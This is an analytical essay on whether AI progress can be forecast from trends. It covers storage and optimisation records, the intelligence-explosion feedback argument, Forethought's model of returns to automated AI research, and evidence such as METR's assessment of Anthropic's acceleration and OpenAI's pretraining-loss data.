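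Even a correct forecast of a trend line may not show when an important change in the world will come. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that a steady line often continues for another year or two. The difficulty is knowing which height on the graph corresponds to such a change. Chess ratings could be forecast years ahead because every point has a meaning in games won, whereas a fall of 0.1 in a language model's loss has no such fixed meaning.

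### The record of storage and optimisation

AI Impacts' 21 areas do not include data storage or optimisation software, but the same test can be applied to the figures for both. Hard disk density grew by 25% to 100% a year. Even if density doubled in one year after growing at only 25%, the gain would equal ln(2) ÷ ln(1.25), or 3.1 years of progress at the earlier rate, a jump of 2.1 years. The world's total storage capacity in 2014 was about four years ahead of the trend from 2000 to 2007, though part of that lead may come from the change in how Hilbert compiled the figures. The clearest break in the storage trend was the slowdown after 2010.

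Storage has plausibly improved smoothly because several large companies compete on price per byte, which is close to what buyers want, and because a new recording method must beat a mature product before anyone will pay for it. The second reason helps to explain why heat-assisted recording arrived slowly. Storage could still help to cause a jump elsewhere by letting a method that had been improving separately compete for the first time, as the growing range of aeroplanes did in 1919. AlexNet partly fits this pattern, although its designers needed labels and fast chips more than disk space.

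Progress in optimisation has been more uneven, but mostly in proven guarantees rather than everyday running times. The best candidate for a practical jump, CPLEX 6.5, is borderline at most.

Solvers on graphics processors followed the course that Christiano expects of a new method. They started weak, improved quickly and overtook the established solvers first on very large problems. Companies with problems of that size could have seen the change coming if they had followed the new solvers from 2021, but not if they had followed only the speed of their existing solver.

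## Whether AI-assisted research turns steady gains into rapid ones

AI that can do research may progress differently from data storage and convex optimisation, because each improvement could speed up the work that leads to the next. A bigger disk does little to help engineers design the next disk, and a faster solver does little to help mathematicians invent a better one. This feedback in AI had probably begun by late 2026, when the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. How far the feedback goes depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find and on whether research can keep its pace without using more and more chips.

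### The feedback argument

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, framed this as a quantitative question of how much ability an AI gains by using its existing ability to improve itself.

He began with a simpler process, the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A neutron can split a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons. If each neutron leads to k new ones on average, a single neutron from outside produces a total of

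1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

The total is 2 for k = 0.5, 10 for k = 0.9 and 100 for k = 0.99, and it has no limit at k = 1. Fermi's team raised k gradually by adding layers of uranium bricks, and Fermi calculated that the pile would pass k = 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. The 57th layer was much like those below it, so a steady increase in an input was enough to change how the pile behaved. At k = 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down.

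The doubling took as long as two minutes only because 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without these delayed neutrons, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. Delays matter for AI too, because a company can run better software almost at once but has to wait for a factory to make better chips.

Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes, and did not claim that AI must behave like uranium. In the first, returns shrink so fast that the process dies out. For example, if a million hours of work yield log₁₀(1,000,000) = 6 units of improvement, reinvesting those 6 units as extra hours raises the total to only 6.000003. In the second, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy. In the third, which he defended, an AI improves itself far faster than people ever improved their technology, because people could not use their inventions to enlarge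 or speed up their own brains. He also pointed out that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken to produce *Homo erectus*. This suggests that returns to intelligence need not collapse, but it is little evidence of how hard the next step is for engineers.

### Hanson's objections

Yudkowsky tentatively attributed the second outcome to the economist Robin Hanson. The world economy already reinvests its discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. On this view, one AI would add very little to the research of billions of people, so progress in AI would depend mainly on everyone else's work. Hanson had predicted that the economy might eventually take between a month and a year to double, but he doubted that a single project could leave the rest of the world behind. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming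 Bias, he argued that most progress consists of many small improvements by many groups, which can buy or copy one another's work.

After Grace found that algorithms in several fields had improved about as fast as computer chips, Hanson suggested in 2013 that faster chips had made much of the software progress possible. If so, a million AI researchers with no new chips might soon run out of useful things to try.

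The first objection looks weaker than it did in 2008, because a few companies now do much of the leading research and use their best models before anyone else can. The second objection is still central to the debate.

### Forethought's model of the loop

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, is about what would happen if AI did all the research on AI software while the number of chips stayed fixed. In its simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and it takes two papers, and so two months, to double the efficiency of the software. The same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish it in a month and a half and progress speeds up, but if it takes six, they need three months and progress slows down.

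The general model has a single important number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. To double software efficiency once, total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. But there are also twice as many AI researchers to do that work. Therefore

length of next doubling ÷ length of last doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

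The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month.

| r | Work compared with the last doubling | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 85 years |
| 1 | 2 times | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 months |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 | 3.3 months |

Ideas become harder to find in all three rows. Progress speeds up if the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty, which happens when r is above 1. For r = 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 3.4 months. That is impossible, so r must fall at some point. Forethought expects it to reach zero at the physical limits of what fixed hardware can do, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

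Progress can also be fast for a while when r is below 1. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times more efficient in under a year. Forethought estimated that in early 2025 software efficiency was doubling about every six months, or fourfold in a year.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research effort. Forethought collected five estimates by Epoch AI. The last column gives the formula's result for each.

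| Field | Estimate of r | Each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 19% longer |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 6% shorter |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) | 18% shorter |
| Learning games from less data | 1.6 | 23% shorter |
| Boolean satisfiability | 3.5 | 39% shorter |

Forethought gives most weight to image recognition because it is closest to modern AI. Forethought also made a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The typical family of algorithms in Sherry and Thompson's study improved by 28% a year on very large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which suggests an r of about 4. After allowing for better ways to use a trained model and for wholly new abilities, Forethought estimated as its best guess that r was between 1 and 4.

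These estimates have serious weaknesses. The number of people in a field is a poor measure of useful research, since one excellent researcher may contribute more than a hundred others. The image recognition figure measures the fall in computation needed to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers the chips can run depends on the computation needed to run a trained model. Above all, computing power grew throughout the period, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from faster machines, as Hanson suspected.

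For this last reason, Forethought lowered its range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware. At the bottom of that range each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at the top it takes 29% less time. The model therefore shows what the outcome depends on but not which outcome is likely, although Forethought considers an explosion at least fairly likely.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, was an early working example of the loop. The system uses language models to suggest changes to a program, scores each new version automatically, and starts the next round of suggestions from the best versions. It found a rule for assigning jobs to Google's data centres that recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. It also made one of the calculations used to train Gemini, Google's main language model, 23% faster. This cut the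 total training time by 1% for Gemini, which was one of the models that powered AlphaEvolve.

Engineers measured these savings directly in working systems, so the figures are more certain than any estimate of r. AI found the improved code, while people chose the problems and wrote the scoring programs. But the savings contributed little to progress. If training compute doubles every five months, a 1% saving equals about two days of growth.

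### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence of a larger effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing and staff numbers. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

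Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's models may have been better than their earlier scores suggested, or less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

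METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, without AI's help progress would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than 1.9 times. METR thought faster growth in training compute was not the cause, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

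Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' work. Suppose computing and software used to contribute equally to progress, one unit each. If computing still contributes one unit, software must contribute three for the total to double from two to four. If software progress depends equally on researchers' work and on experiments, and the computing power for experiments does not change, tripling software progress takes 3² = 9 times as much work. Cotra's range for this multiple is 4 to 9. She suggests that about 10 is now more likely, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12.

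Code output is a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output does not mean eight times as much research, because research also needs computing power and work other than coding. For example, if coding took half of researchers' time and AI made it eight times faster, the same work would take 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.56 of the original time, so research would be about 1.8 times as fast.

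Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and some of the acceleration then comes from that purchase. The model he uses is

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

He concludes that AI's share is below 50%. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. If labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

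The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause. If the company bought the extra computing power because AI had made it worth buying, AI still caused the whole gain. But the distinction matters for a regulator, because limits on research computing could remove part of the acceleration without any limits on the use of AI.

### The fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers track how well their models predict a fixed collection of unseen text before any further training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, used log-perplexity, which is the loss for predicting the next token:

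log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the correct token)

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the results. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model with a score of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

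The fall became about seven times steeper in February 2026, in the fit by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham. By AI Impacts' measure, nine months at the new rate put OpenAI about 4.6 years ahead of the old trend:

(0.156 × 0.75 ÷ 0.022) − 0.75 ≈ 4.6 years

However, the old trend was unusually slow, which makes the lead look larger. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when OpenAI was making most of its progress in later stages of training. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the loss fell by 0.08, which would take six months at the new rate, and those two models came out no more than about a year apart. The pace of 2026 may therefore be closer to a return to fast progress in initial training than to something entirely new.

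Mowshowitz also mentions that the measurements may contain errors, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4 and the collection of test text is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that among reasoning models anyone can download, those with the same loss still improved about half as fast as the best ones.

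Nobody has published an estimate of how much AI contributed to the faster fall. OpenAI expects AI to contribute more in future. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. He also expects further transformative abilities when the score reaches 0.68 to 0.70. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken 2.7 years at the old rate but takes less than five months at the new one.

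### Limited computing power for experiments

AI researchers still need chips to test their ideas. In the formula Tadepalli uses, doubling the number of AI researchers without adding research compute makes progress only 2^0.55 = 1.46 times as fast. Successive doublings then take less time only if r is above 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8. Of the five fields in the table of estimates, only Boolean satisfiability has an estimated r above that threshold.

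Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computing power experiments need. If every doubling of efficiency halves the computing power needed for an experiment, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and the threshold returns to 1. AI researchers could also catch mistakes before a test begins, stop it as soon as the result is clear, or learn more from small tests. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power.

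Small tests work less well for ideas whose value depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over older networks grows with computing power, so researchers who could only run small tests would have greatly underestimated it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing, which would halve r. The estimate for image recognition would then fall from 1.4 to 0.7, which could well prevent an explosion.

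Training time is another limit, because the largest models take months to train and each generation must be finished before it can help develop the next. Companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training, so that the next generation arrives sooner but improves less. In Forethought's example, a 30-fold gain could make a training run three times shorter and leave a factor of ten for improving the model.

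### Data for the loop

A shortage of human text seems less likely to stop the loop than a shortage of chips. Part of software progress is learning the same skills from less data, and researchers can use the same dataset in many experiments. Forethought expects data quality to be a bigger problem than quantity. Developers have improved their data by filtering out bad text and paying experts to demonstrate their work. An AI that is better than the experts cannot learn much from their demonstrations, so it has to produce better examples itself, which takes computing power.

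Today's models understand the Transformer well because people have written millions of explanations of it and programs that use it. If an AI invented a replacement, the next model would have almost nothing to learn from and might be worse at using the new method than the old one. The AI could write its own explanations, but current models need far more examples than a person does.

Forethought argues that these data problems would slow every doubling by a similar proportion without preventing acceleration. With r = 2 and every doubling taking 50% longer, the first three would take 1.5, 1.06 and 0.75 months instead of 1, 0.71 and 0.5. The argument fails if the slowdown grows with each doubling. For r = 2, data problems that lengthened each successive doubling by a further 41% would cancel the acceleration. For r = 1.1, a further 6 or 7% would be enough.

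Patel and Han found that better data had saved more computing than better training recipes. If past gains came largely from collecting good human writing, an estimate of r based on them may be too high once that source runs out. Forethought acknowledges this but notes that progress may not have slowed in areas where data is already close to the best human quality.

### Adoption outside the laboratory

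Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in their November 2026 essay "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities. They expect abilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but do not assume it will lead to superintelligence. A hospital that wants to use a better diagnostic model, for instance, still has to train its staff, change its procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

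Slow adoption limits AI's effects on society more than it limits the loop in which AI speeds up AI research, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is ready. Slow adoption could still weaken the loop if slow sales left the company with less money for chips.

They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on work that a computer can check and on open-ended work. In research, it is easy to check whether a calculation has been sped up, but hard to check a decision about which of a hundred ideas deserves a month of computing. METR's figures also come from well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw signs that this might change soon.

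*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against an imminent slowdown, but limits that hardly matter now could become the main ones once AI does nearly all the work.

### Acceleration without a jump

Forethought does not assume a sudden jump in ability. If software efficiency had been doubling every six months, each new doubling would equal only half a year of progress at the old rate, however quickly it came, which is far below AI Impacts' threshold of ten years. But if r = 2 and the first doubling took one month, ten doublings would take 3.3 months and put software about 4.7 years ahead of the old trend.

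Anthropic's measured acceleration is far smaller. At 1.9 times the old rate, the company moves 0.9 years further ahead of its earlier trend each year, and would need about 11 years to get ten years ahead. If the rate itself rose 1.9-fold every year, the lead would be 0.9 years after one year, 3.5 after two and 9.4 after three, and would pass ten early in the fourth year. A strong feedback loop would produce this second path, but one year of data is not enough to tell the two paths apart. Epoch AI had the same difficulty telling a sharp break from smooth acceleration when reasoning models arrived.

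Removing the last human bottlenecks could also make a steady process speed up sharply. Suppose AI does a share f of the research work almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. The whole process then runs 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as fast, the same formula as in the reactor. Automating 90% of the work gives a tenfold speed-up, and automating 99% gives a hundredfold speed-up. The last few percentage points therefore matter far more than the first few, unless computing power has become the limit by then.

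Progress that looks gradual to a company's staff may look sudden to outsiders. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the data on Anthropic's public models can be read as one step up, with the release of a model called Mythos, and no other change in pace. With the unreleased models included, the data look more like continuous acceleration. If companies keep their best models private for longer, each release will look more abrupt, even if internal progress is smooth.

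### Storage and optimisation in the loop

Storage plays almost no special part in the feedback loop. AI researchers may generate huge numbers of worked examples, but a million of them, at 100,000 tokens each, take up only 0.4 terabytes, or about $8 of disk space at Seagate's average price. More experiments would produce more saved copies of models, and a company might have to buy extra drives during a shortage, but those costs would still be small compared with the cost of the chips.

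A better optimiser contributes more directly, because it reduces the compute needed for both experiments and final training runs. But past gains have been modest. Adam and Muon with Hyperball together gave a 2.6-fold saving, which is 1.4 doublings of efficiency, and a thousandfold gain needs ten. Optimisers would have to improve much faster than they have so far to drive the loop.

Solvers contribute even less directly. The estimate of r for linear programming is just above 1, but a solver does not do research, so making it faster does not add researchers as Forethought's model requires. A faster solver can save computing power elsewhere, as AlphaEvolve's rule for scheduling jobs did. The AI-found algorithm for linear programming shows that AI can now solve major problems in optimisation theory, but it will speed up AI research only if it reduces the resources that some part of that research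 needs.

Convex optimisation also gives an example of returns to research running out. Nesterov's method is already optimal among methods that use only gradients, so no number of AI researchers could find another of that kind with a better worst-case convergence rate. For that problem, r is effectively zero. No such limit is known for training neural networks as a whole, because researchers can change the network, the data and the task as well as the optimiser.
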